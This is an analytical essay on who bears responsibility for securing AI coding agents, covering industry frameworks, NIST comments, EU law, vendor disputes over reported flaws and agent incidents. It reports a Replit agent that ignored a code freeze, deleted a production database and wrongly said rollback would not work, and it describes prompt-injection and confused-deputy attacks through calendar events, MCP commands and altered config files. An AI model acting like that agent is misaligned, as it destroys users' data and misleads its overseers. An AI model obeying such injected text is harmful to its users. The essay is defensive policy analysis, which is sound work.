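The rule of one accountable party mostly holds for repairs, because each fix has an owner. CoSAI's stated aim is to replace arguments about fault with the question of which controls failed and who must repair them. The rule does not hold for compensation, because the framework gives the customers four responsible parties for one loss without saying how much of it each should bear.

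Responsibility is also hard to divide between the developer and the organisation. Suppose the organisation asked for a chatbot that could look up orders, the developer connected it to the whole customer table, and sensitive data leaked. The developer should have limited the connection, but the organisation may never have said that the table held sensitive data. Either party could have prevented the leak, so each can reasonably blame the other.

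CoSAI also relaxes the rule elsewhere. Its table of evidence requirements lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers, though this may only mean that different components in a layer have different owners. The clearer exception is for highly autonomous agents, where the agent platform's provider "assumes shared accountability with the application developer" for the agent's behaviour.

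Some sharing of responsibility may be unavoidable when agents work together. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, set out the views of Perplexity, a company that sells AI search and agents. They describe how an agent with few privileges can induce a more privileged one to carry out a sensitive operation. Each agent may stay within its own permissions while the pair does something nobody authorised. Li and colleagues conclude that this makes it hard to trace responsibility to a single component.

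### How autonomy moves accountability

CoSAI sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, L0 to L5, and changes who is accountable for their behaviour as the level rises.

| Level | What people do | Who is mainly accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| L0–L1 | Start or approve each action | The user or their organisation |
| L2–L3 | Approve plans, or supervise the agent within guardrails | The application developer |
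| L4–L5 | Handle exceptions, or review the work afterwards | The agent provider and application developer together |

At the top two levels, the organisation still has to define the agent's boundaries and the means of stopping it.

Claude Code with manual approval resembles the lowest levels, while auto mode resembles the middle or upper ones. By CoSAI's reasoning, Anthropic took on more accountability when it made auto mode the default, since it is both the developer and the provider. But Claude Code's warning about bypass mode requires the user to accept responsibility, even though the agent has the most freedom in that mode. The two positions could be reconciled by holding the user responsible for choosing the mode and Anthropic responsible for how the agent behaves in it, but the warning does not distinguish between these responsibilities.

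CoSAI's scheme makes sense because people have less chance to prevent a mistake when the agent acts alone. But it also gives vendors an incentive to keep approval prompts that few people read, since the prompts leave the user formally in charge of each action. Testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked few of the dangerous commands, which suggests that clicking "yes" is weak grounds for shifting accountability to the user.

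CoSAI also asks for more oversight as agents become more autonomous. For L4 and L5 agents, it wants organisations to test the kill switch monthly or after each deployment, review permissions regularly and keep full action logs. Its implementation plan starts with 30 days of assessment and then 90 days of implementation. The suggested governance committee has an executive sponsor and a lead for each of the five layers, so a ten-person firm would need six of its staff to fill it.

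### The Agent Owner

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)*, released on 22 June 2026, builds on the Alliance's catalogue of 247 control objectives for AI. The catalogue divides them among five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and customer. The Alliance designed the catalogue for AI services in general, so the new model maps the roles onto ten layers of an agent's architecture and identifies gaps specific to agents.

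It also introduces the Agent Owner, who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". If an agent passes part of its work to a sub-agent, the owner still answers for what the sub-agent does. In the chatbot example, an Agent Owner would give affected customers one party to approach, whichever control had failed. Having an owner would also settle who is responsible inside a company, a question some respondents to the Alliance's January survey could not answer.

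This is compatible with CoSAI's approach, because the owner can answer to outsiders while each supplier answers to the owner for its own component. However, an owner cannot retrain the model or rewrite a vendor's harness. A bank can cite its accountability when demanding better terms and evidence from suppliers, but a freelancer who installs a coding agent has to accept the terms on offer or choose another product.

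### Who should provide the sandbox

The frameworks differ on who is responsible for sandboxing, the most important control in this subject. The Frontier Model Forum's June brief lists five kinds of party: model developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties such as merchants whose sites agents visit, and users. It makes model developers responsible for continuing work on prompt injection and users responsible for deciding how much access to grant. It defines providers of tools and harnesses but assigns them no task, even though a harness vendor chooses whether its sandbox is on by default.

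OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for corporate security teams, divides duties by who operates each part. If a provider runs the agent platform, the provider often becomes responsible for isolating customers and securing the service. If the harness runs on a company's own laptop or server, the company controls the environment where commands run, and the model provider operates only the model service. OpenAI states that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome".

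| Document | Where sandboxing falls |
|---|---|
| CoSAI's framework | Providers of agent platforms and frameworks, with cloud platforms supplying secure containers |
| Frontier Model Forum's brief | Deployers, as an established practice they can use |
| Anthropic's NIST filing | Deployers, as an established practice they can use |
| OpenAI's guide | Whoever controls the execution environment, so the company itself when the harness runs locally |

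OpenAI's products are stricter than its guide on this point. The guide describes who controls a machine, but Codex has its sandbox on by default even though it runs on the customer's machine. A vendor can therefore limit its own agent on a customer's machine without taking over the machine.

CoSAI's answer is the best starting point for ordinary coding agents, for the same reason that AWS was better placed than its customers to prevent publicly open storage buckets. The deployer still has to decide which folders, accounts and sites the agent needs.

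Some decisions always belong to the deployer. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount are within the agent's limits, but renewing would commit the company to a contract nobody asked for. OpenAI recommends separate approval for new commitments. A vendor can supply the approval mechanism, but only the company knows which commitments it has authorised.

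### Anthropic's four layers have no owners

Some commentators report that Anthropic has already divided responsibility for securing agents between the model provider and the customer. Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, writes that Anthropic's framework has four layers "with the model provider owning only the first". On this reading, the customer is responsible for the harness, the tools and the environment.

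Neither of the Anthropic documents behind this claim assigns those owners. The company's March filing to NIST describes the four layers and the controls available at each. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an April post that Pik treats as the source of the model, lists the same layers and concludes that security depends on "choices made by every party involved".

Both documents also describe work that Anthropic does outside the model, as a maker of products. In the filing, Anthropic says it faces agent security "across the full stack" because it makes both models and products. It describes permission dialogues, a reviewed directory of connectors, and execution environments that it restricts more tightly in some products than in others.

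Pik's reading has some basis. The filing says that model developers "have work to do" on resisting attacks and that deployers can use sandboxing, narrow credentials, monitoring and audit logs. The April post also defines the harness more loosely, as the instructions and guardrails the model works under. In its business expenses example, the harness might include an instruction to flag anything above $100, the kind of rule a customer would write. But Anthropic writes most of the harness in Claude Code, so "the customer owns the harness" would be wrong for that product.

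Pik works for Backslash, which advertises its software as protection for "the three layers that Anthropic says are yours", so the mistaken reading also supports its sales pitch. Anthropic's own version has a different weakness: it doesn't name owners, which leaves unclear whether the vendor or the customer should turn on an optional sandbox.

### The NIST docket

In January 2026, NIST requested comments on agent security to inform voluntary guidelines, with a deadline of 9 March (*CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*). Pik reports 932 public comments. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a roundup for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted over 80 substantive ones.

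The most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks instead of building a new one. Many filers agreed that indirect prompt injection is the leading threat and that a model's own resistance is not enough. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike all wanted at least one fixed control outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) combined such controls with defences that use a model's reasoning, and asked for research on how to grant agents access to tools.

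NIST staff members Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report similar agreement in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. Commenters widely saw agents as posing new threats, and saw those threats as a barrier to adoption. They also thought that basic security principles still apply but need adapting.

Vendors differed over which control should come first, and their positions often matched what they sell. Okta, an identity company, wanted agents to have their own digital identities. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, argued for virtual machines over containers. These arguments may still be right. But Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that if NIST adopts one company's design as the standard, every competitor has to build around it.

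In its filing, Anthropic asked NIST to concentrate on measuring and evaluating models, and argued that product controls vary too much for outsiders to standardise easily. But it did ask NIST to explain what "secure-by-default" should mean for developers of tools. It made no similar request about harnesses, whose defaults Anthropic and its competitors set themselves.

Anthropic also raised a problem with the US federal definition of a security incident, which involves somebody acting "without lawful authority". An agent that deletes the wrong emails with its user's permission may not fit, so a company that follows the definition closely might never start its incident procedure. Microsoft raised the same problem.

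Small developers shared the large companies' dislike of detailed rules but worried more about fixed costs. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warned against "overly prescriptive or blanket" regulation. ACT (2026), which represents small and medium-sized developers, asked for a basic set of practices that teams without compliance staff could follow, with stricter expectations for riskier uses. It cited a Reuters report that some small suppliers had considered leaving the defence industry because of the cost of new US cybersecurity rules. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, ACT was the only filer to directly raise the danger of shutting out small developers.

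ACT wanted duties to depend on an agent's authority, meaning what actions it can take, which credentials it holds and how tightly its environment confines it. It did not ask for an exemption based on size. A two-person company that gives an agent control of a live payment system would therefore face strict expectations. In its general principles for AI, ACT also says that whoever has the knowledge and ability to reduce a risk should have an incentive to do so. Applying that principle to defaults would put much of the burden on vendors.

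These differences matter even though NIST's guidelines will be voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and they expect government buyers and insurers to require compliance with it. A company that ignored the standard might then have trouble defending itself after an accident.

### Guidance from six national agencies

Government security agencies have published their own advice for organisations that adopt agents. NCSC-NZ's page for *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, dated 1 May 2026, lists six agencies as co-authors: those of New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and two from the United States, CISA and the NSA.

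The guidance is meant to help organisations "design, develop, deploy and operate" agents, so it addresses both the companies that build them and those that use them. It covers attacks on agents and harm from an agent's own behaviour, including risks from components, integrations and later uses. Like the industry frameworks, it is advisory, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal, though a regulator or court could later ask an organisation why it did so.

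### What the contracts say about losses

CoSAI leaves penalties and compensation to law and contracts. It recommends that organisations using fully autonomous agents obtain clauses that make the provider accountable for the agents' decisions, but standard terms give customers much less.

OpenAI's general consumer terms in late 2025 offered the service "as is" and capped the company's liability at $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms had a similar cap, based on the previous six months. A customer paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, even if an agent had wiped out work worth $50,000.

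Both companies' business terms generally limited liability to about a year's fees, with exceptions. A large customer can negotiate, and its annual fees may be substantial, but a small company that pays for a few subscriptions is in nearly the same position as a consumer. The caps apply only as far as the law permits, and European consumer law restricts them.

A contract between a vendor and its customer does not settle what the customer owes to other people. CoSAI cites Air Canada, whose chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement fare policy to a passenger. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay the passenger $812.02. A company that uses an agent to deal with the public may face claims far above what it can recover from the agent's vendor.

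### What EU law requires, and when

Three European Union laws create binding duties or liability that apply to at least some agents.

| Law | Who it binds | Main requirement here | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Labs | For the most capable models: test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Security and oversight duties | Originally 2 August 2026 for most systems |
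| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers | Give early warning of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Manufacturers | Sell products in a secure default configuration | 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and some other businesses | Compensate people harmed by defective products, including software | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

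#### The AI Act

The AI Act separates the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. The provider of a high-risk system must make it resistant to manipulation by outsiders, and prompt injection fits that description well. Its deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months.

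In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Most coding agents fall outside these rules whichever date applies, because the high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, not fixing bugs. But an employer that uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants may have turned it into a high-risk system. The Act can then treat the employer as the provider, with the provider's heavier duties, so the division of responsibility can change after purchase depending on how the customer uses the agent.

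#### Secure by default

The Cyber Resilience Act addresses defaults more directly. It covers devices and commercial software that people install, so it would normally cover a coding agent sold for use on a laptop. It mostly excludes services that run entirely in a browser. From December 2027, manufacturers must supply products with a secure default configuration, based on an assessment of the product's risks. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a product tailor-made for that customer.

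The Act does not mention sandboxes for agents. A vendor could argue that an automated reviewer is a secure enough default and that a strict sandbox would stop the product from doing its job. A regulator could reply that the vendor already ships a sandbox, knows that most of the risk comes from commands, and still leaves the sandbox off by default. The regulator's argument looks stronger when a competitor turns its own sandbox on by default, but no authority can enforce this duty before December 2027.

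The reporting duty already applies. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its agent must give early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72. The duty helps when a product has a vulnerability, but it may not cover an agent that misunderstood a request.

#### Product liability

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of negligence. A court can consider the product's cybersecurity when deciding whether it was defective. The manufacturer cannot remove this liability through its terms of service, so the $100 caps would not block a valid claim.

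The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but only for individuals, and not for data used professionally. Three versions of the same accident show the effect:

- An agent with a defect deletes a person's family photographs. The owner may have a claim for the cost of recovering them.
- The agent deletes a company's customer database. The company has no claim under the Directive and has to rely on its contract or other national law.
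- The agent leaks personal data from that database. The leak itself is not one of the kinds of damage that the Directive covers, though data protection law may give the people affected a claim.

The photographs' owner would still have to show that the product was defective and caused the loss. The Directive makes this easier by allowing courts to order companies to disclose evidence and, in some technically complex cases, allowing courts to presume a defect. Cases where an agent follows a vague instruction in an unexpected way will be hard, because a court would have to decide how safe people are entitled to expect the agent to be.

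European law also handles CoSAI's chatbot problem differently. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person can claim full compensation from any organisation that handled the data and bears some responsibility for the damage, even if others are also responsible. That organisation can then recover the others' shares from them. The Product Liability Directive has a similar rule for manufacturers. The victim does not need to work out which layer failed before claiming compensation.

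#### Volunteer tools

Both the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive exclude free and open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity. Many of the tools for coding agents began as hobby projects, and a developer who publishes a sandbox as a hobby would not normally owe damages under the Directive if it failed. The exclusion depends on the activity as well as the licence, so a company that sells an open-source sandbox can still be liable.

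Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, such as maintaining a security policy and cooperating with authorities. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the Enclave sandbox, may fall into this group.

If a company builds a volunteer's sandbox into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for a defect in that component. A small firm that supplies software commercially has less protection than the volunteer, but the larger manufacturer can agree not to recover compensation from it. A company that relies on unpaid code therefore has a financial reason to review it, and perhaps to pay someone to maintain it.

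## Vulnerability reports: disputes over who must fix agent tools

Responsibility for each part of an agent can be set out in a framework, but a company that receives a vulnerability report must first decide whether the report describes a flaw. In four disputes from 2026, security researchers showed that an attacker could run code on someone's computer through an agent or its tools. The companies mostly replied that the product was working as designed, or that the customer had already chosen to trust the source of the attack.

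A company that accepts a report usually fixes the product and may publish an advisory with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. Many flaws also get a severity score from 0 to 10. A company with a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reports, can instead close a report as "informative", meaning it sees no security impact.

### How MCP starts local tool servers

An agent can start an MCP server as a program on the same computer. The agent's software runs a command from a configuration entry, and the two programs then exchange messages through standard input and output (stdio). This is normally what the developer wants if the developer wrote the command. It becomes dangerous if an application lets a stranger supply the command, or if hostile text leads an agent to change the entry.

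OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (April 2026) describes applications with both problems. OX ran commands on six live platforms, and 9 of 11 MCP directories accepted its malicious test server. Flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* explains that the command runs even if the program is not an MCP server, because the software checks this only after starting the program.

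OX wanted Anthropic to change the official libraries that developers use to build MCP tools. It proposed running only commands listed in a fixed manifest, blocking high-risk programs by default, and making developers switch on a "dangerous mode" for commands assembled while the application runs. It also wanted directories to require signed servers. Anthropic declined all four proposals.

#### What Anthropic said

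According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the only word Anthropic put on the record was "expected". OX reports that Anthropic also considers stdio a secure default and says developers must check their inputs. Anthropic did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

flyingpenguin reproduces a longer reply that OX received, in which Anthropic wrote, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". If OX copied it accurately, Anthropic defended the default in its own words. But the quoted reply does not mention developers checking inputs, so that part still depends on OX's paraphrase.

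The MCP project's documents are consistent with it, though. A published summary of the security policy for Anthropic's protocol says that the libraries do not protect the two ends of a stdio connection from each other, because a malicious server can already run code once somebody has started it. Cantina's *mcp stdio code execution risk* adds that the project's guidance treats setting up a local server as a code-execution risk and calls for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing. The project therefore acknowledges the danger but leaves protection to the application that starts the server.

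Other companies gave similar answers. LangChain, which makes a library for building agents, told OX that it was "the responsibility of the application author to validate and sanitize inputs". Google called the behaviour in its Gemini CLI agent a known issue and planned no fix soon. Cursor pointed out that a user has to accept any change to the configuration file.

#### Checking the exposure figures

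OX's headline figure of more than 150 million downloads appears to combine the counts for three packages. flyingpenguin lists 73 million for Anthropic's Python library, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on Anthropic's library, so one installation can count twice.

The figure of 200,000 servers is an estimate, about 27 times the 7,374 that OX found through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. flyingpenguin calls those 7,374 servers vulnerable, while OX's own summary calls them publicly accessible. A publicly accessible server is vulnerable to this attack only if it also lets outsiders influence the command. A narrower figure is 915 publicly accessible copies of LangFlow, an agent-building tool that OX could take over without logging in.

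#### What changed downstream

OX Security's summary lists ten affected products. Developers had released fixes for three and added a warning for one, and OX marked the other six only as "Reported". A separate list of rejected reports in OX's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* includes Amazon and NVIDIA as well as Anthropic. Some companies answered that the commands ran inside a sandbox. OX accepted that this protects other users' data, but noted that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

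Anthropic changed the documentation after OX's first report, according to flyingpenguin, and now advises caution with stdio connections. It did not change the code.

Flowise, another tool for building agents, already filtered its inputs by permitting only certain commands and removing special characters. OX got around the filter by using options the permitted commands accept. flyingpenguin takes this as proof that application developers cannot solve the problem. But the bypass also counts against OX's proposal to block risky programs by default, because a filter in the official libraries could fail in the same way. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's best technical argument in similar terms: filtering would either break stdio or move the attack one layer down.

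A fixed manifest would be stronger, because an outsider could not supply a new command. But someone would still have to decide which commands to include, and each application would be protected only after its developers updated the library. OX therefore overstates its case when it claims that one change would instantly protect every project, though at least one of its proposals looks useful.

### Claude's desktop extensions

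Extensions connect Anthropic's desktop app to other software, such as a calendar or a program that runs commands. In February 2026, the security company LayerX disclosed that a single Google Calendar event could let an attacker run code on a user's computer through these extensions. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, which reflects how bad an attack could be but doesn't account for how many people have a vulnerable combination of extensions.

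*On the Threat Model* (2026), a second-hand account by an AI agent, quotes Anthropic as replying that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the attacks a product is supposed to withstand. Anthropic called the integration a local development tool that runs in the user's own environment, and declined to fix the flaw.

The attack uses the agent's ordinary abilities. A prompt injection in the event leads Claude to pass a command to another extension that can run it. The extensions run without a sandbox and with full system privileges. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority.

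Anthropic can fairly argue that the user installed the extensions and that each one did its job. But a person who installs a calendar extension has not agreed to let anyone who writes a calendar entry run commands. The danger comes from how the extensions combine, and it is hard to see when installing them one at a time. Anthropic knows how its app combines them and could require approval before text from one leads to a command in another. It could also sandbox extensions that run code, as it advised in its own NIST filing.

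*On the Threat Model*, dated 7 March, mentions no fix but predicts that pressure from competitors and bad publicity will eventually lead Anthropic to tighten the limits.

### Approval that outlasts the files

When a developer first opens a project in Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI, the agent asks whether to trust the folder. If the developer agrees, the agent loads the project's configuration files, some of which can start programs. If an attacker later takes over a colleague's account, they can change one of those files to run a new command. When the developer downloads the latest version of the project and opens the agent, it runs that command without asking again.

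*Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security firm Mindgard, reports that all three companies rejected this as a vulnerability after Mindgard submitted it in February 2026. Below are Mindgard's summaries of their reasons.

| Company | How it closed the report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Informative | Trusting a folder covers its later contents, and teams should use code review to catch bad changes |
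| OpenAI | Informational | The user had already trusted the folder, and asking again could cause approval fatigue |
| Google | Won't fix, intended behaviour | Trust applies to the folder |

Mindgard replies that users cannot tell from the dialogue that they are approving every future change by every future contributor. It also doubts that a reviewer would notice one changed word in a configuration file among forty other files, particularly if the reviewer doesn't know that the word starts a program.

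Its proposed fix is to record a digital fingerprint of each relevant file when the user approves the folder. At the start of each session, the agent would compare the files with those fingerprints. If a file had changed, the agent would show what changed and who changed it, then ask for approval before running anything from the file. Codex already calculates a fingerprint of the project's configuration, so OpenAI has part of the mechanism.

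OpenAI's concern about fatigue is reasonable in general, but this prompt would probably be rare. Mindgard expects that most users wouldn't see it in an ordinary week because these files seldom change, though it gives no measurements. A bigger problem is that people may approve the change anyway. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked only about 17% of clearly dangerous commands even early in a session.

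A team is more likely than one person to notice a problem. If 20 developers each had an independent 17% chance of refusing the change, the chance that at least one would refuse is 1 − 0.83<sup>20</sup>, or about 98%. That person could warn the others, although some might already have run the command. A sandbox around the programs that the configuration starts would also protect those who had, as long as the changed file could not loosen it. This is a concern with Codex, where Mindgard found that project configuration can affect the sandbox and approval settings.

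Attackers already use such files. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a worm that planted the same malicious program in configuration files for seven developer tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. This does not establish that Miasma relied on old approvals.

Other products do ask again, which shows that the control is practical. In August 2025, the security company Check Point disclosed that Cursor tied its approval of an MCP server to the server's name, so a new command under the old name ran without a prompt. According to Mindgard, Cursor released a fix 13 days after the disclosure. Microsoft's VS Code editor also asks for confirmation when an MCP server's configuration changes.

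### Cursor and the planted program

When Cursor opened a project on Windows, it searched several places for Git, including the project folder. An attacker could put a malicious program in that folder under Git's name, and Cursor would run it. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a harmless test in which Cursor repeatedly opened the Windows calculator.

Mindgard reported the flaw on 15 December 2025. A month later, Cursor's head of security said that an automated invitation to the bug bounty programme had failed. HackerOne, the platform that runs the programme, first closed the report as "informative", then reopened it after reproducing the problem. Mindgard asked for updates from February to April without getting a substantive answer, and published the details on 14 July.

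Cursor's first public response suggested it would fix the flaw. It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* quotes a spokesperson telling the news site Dark Reading, "I can confirm we are addressing this". According to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Cursor's fuller reply in Dark Reading instead held customers responsible for judging the repositories they open.

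Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) cites a "shared responsibility model", under which customers choose the repositories, prompts, MCP servers and tools they bring into Cursor. Attacks that depend on malicious material already present there generally fall outside the company's bug bounty programme. Cursor also apologised for its slow communication and pointed customers to Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode.

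A company can decide which reports it pays for, but that does not settle whether it should fix the product. Mindgard noted that Workspace Trust was off by default, so a new user would not have been prompted to decide whether to trust the folder. Restricted mode also disables the AI features, and Mindgard argued that Cursor had not shown that this mode would stop the attack. Developers often open an unfamiliar project to find out whether it is safe.

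The repair was also well understood, since other developers had fixed the same mistake in several Git tools and Git for Windows avoids it by not searching the current folder. In an August update to its post, Cursor reported that it now finds Git at a checked location outside the project. Version 3.13.25 and later include the fix.

*Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in July that Cursor had released the fix shortly before Mindgard went public. That timing is doubtful because Mindgard wrote that the latest version it tested was still vulnerable, although its published test log dates from 30 April. Cursor's original reply also described the risk in the present tense and mentioned no fix.

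The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093*, gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 and says an attack requires user interaction. Mindgard calls the flaw "zero-click". Both descriptions make sense, because someone has to open the project but does not have to click anything afterwards.

### Where vendors draw the line

Cursor rejected another report that summer but fixed the flaw. One of Cursor's features creates a separate copy of a project for the agent to work in, and a file in the project could run a command during setup. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the command ran before Cursor asked whether to trust the project. It also ran outside the sandbox, even if the user had turned it on.

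The security company Manifold reported this on 20 July. Three days later, Cursor released a version that runs the command only after the user grants trust. Cursor then closed the report as informative, arguing that the user had to open an attacker's repository and that Manifold had not shown a way around Workspace Trust. Cursor published no advisory, so users of older versions were less likely to learn of the problem. Manifold said the command still ran outside the sandbox after the update.

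In September, Manifold published a larger set of findings. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight flaws in seven agents that could cause the agents to run a command hidden in a project's Git settings. An ordinary Git download does not copy those settings, so the attacker must deliver the project another way, such as in an archive or on a shared drive.

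Several vendors treated these as flaws in their products. Goose and Cursor had fixed theirs, and OpenAI published three CVE entries for the same kind of problem in Codex, crediting three unrelated research groups. Anthropic had fixed one route in Claude Code, but another still worked on 1 September. The flaws in Qwen Code, Grok Build and Hermes Agent were also still exploitable on that date.

Anthropic's responses are fairly consistent. It fixes Claude Code if a project can run a command before the user trusts the folder, but considers later commands part of what the user accepted. This gives users a clear boundary if they understand the trust prompt, but it doesn't protect people like the developer in Mindgard's example, who trusted a safe project months before somebody changed it.

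A later version of a tool can also undo a fix, exposing every user the upstream repair had protected. Anthropic changed Claude Code in November 2025 so that it no longer ran the relevant Git command before asking for trust, but Manifold found the behaviour again in a June 2026 version. Anthropic then fixed it a second time.

### Who knows, who can act and who bears the loss

The vendors' argument is strongest if the user understood the risk and had a practical way to avoid it. The four disputes differ on both points.

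| Dispute | Who knew of the risk | Who could reduce it | Who would bear most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP's local servers | Library maintainers, and application developers who read the guidance | Maintainers for all applications; each developer for one | The application's operator and its users |
| Claude's extensions | Anthropic, once LayerX reported it | Anthropic through limits on combinations; users by removing an extension | The user, and an employer if it is a work computer |
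| Approved folders | All three vendors from February 2026 | Vendors by checking for changes; teams through code review | The developer and the employer |
| Cursor's search for Git | Cursor from January 2026 at the latest | Cursor by changing the search; administrators by blocking the program | The developer and the employer |

The argument for a vendor fix is very strong for the Cursor flaw. The company knew about it for months while most users did not, and it could repair every future installation without removing a useful feature. Customers could protect themselves by opening projects in a disposable virtual machine, but they first had to learn of the problem. The argument is also strong when files change in an already approved folder, because the agent can detect a changed file more reliably than a person can remember what it contained.

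Vendors may still know less than their users about some decisions. The maintainers of MCP do not know why a company needs to start an unusual internal program through it, so blocking that program by default could break a legitimate system. AWS faced a similar problem with customers whose scripts created public storage buckets.

The researchers' economic argument therefore depends on how many applications a change would break. flyingpenguin counts more than 32,000 code repositories that depend on Anthropic's Python library. Suppose adding a check takes an application's developers two hours, while repairing an application broken by an upstream change takes ten. If all 32,000 needed the check, adding it downstream would take 64,000 hours. An upstream change would take less time if it broke fewer than 20% of them.

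But many applications never let outsiders influence the command. If only a tenth needed the check, the downstream work would fall to 6,400 hours, and the upstream change would take less work only if it broke fewer than 2% of applications. These hours are invented and leave out the time needed to write the upstream change. Counting attacks on applications whose developers never add the check or, like Flowise's, add one that fails would strengthen the case for an upstream change, but OX would still need data on broken applications to show that a particular proposal is worthwhile.

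Under all four arrangements, the customer usually bears the loss, and standard contracts limit what the vendor owes. A vendor may therefore underinvest in a cheap fix because the savings go to others. Anthropic, which created MCP, could at least have required developers to opt in explicitly to risky commands. That would have allowed unusual uses while making each developer notice the decision, although a developer could still opt in without adding any protection.

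### What the published disputes leave out

The companies that reported these flaws also have something to gain. OX added detection of the disputed MCP pattern to its platform after the research, and Mindgard offers help with AI security. Flyingpenguin presents its author's open-source gateway as a solution to the MCP problem. The vendors confirmed much of the technical behaviour, so these interests matter more when judging estimates of exposure or claims that a fix would be easy.

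Published disputes also over-represent refusals. Researchers have less reason to write about a vendor's attitude when it fixes a flaw quickly, and a quiet fix may leave no public record. OX says it made more than 30 disclosures, but its ten-product table and partial list of refusals don't show what share of all those disclosures vendors accepted.

Reports can also overlap. In *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, paddo (2026) notes that five of Manifold's eight reports came back as duplicates, so a tally of reports would include some flaws more than once. The duplicates also mean that at least some vendors had heard about the problem before Manifold contacted them. To compare vendors fairly, a researcher would need each company's full list of distinct reports, including those it closed as intended behaviour and later fixed.

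## Incident reports: who had set the controls when agents caused harm

Most of the flaws in those vulnerability disputes had not yet hurt anyone. Incident reports cover actual harm, or systems left open to it, and describe the controls in place at the time. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to establish who could have set the missing control and who was harmed by its absence.

### Replit's deleted database

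In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, which runs a platform for building and hosting software, deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's database. The blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an article based on an interview with Replit's chief executive. According to that article, Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days on a web app. The database held executives' contact details and was on Replit, as were the app and the agent.

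SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, and had told the agent to show every proposed change first. He gave both instructions in conversation, and the platform did not enforce them. The agent was working on the development version of the app, but it could also alter the production database, which held the live data. Separate development and production databases would have protected the live data even if the agent ignored every instruction.

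Replit was best placed to separate them because it supplied every part of the system. Lemkin could have kept a copy elsewhere, but that would only have limited the damage. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, although Replit's description of the feature, quoted by The Stack, covered database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while the interview article credits Replit with the recovery. Either way, the lasting loss was apparently small.

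Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. Within days, he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan. As AWS eventually did with storage buckets, Replit built a protection into the product instead of relying on customers to set it up. These reports rest largely on Masad's own posts, so they don't show how well the separation works.

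### Exposed OpenClaw installations

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to their other applications. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, it is designed to be accessed from the same machine or through a protected connection, but on 31 January 2026 Censys found more than 21,000 installations exposed to the public internet.

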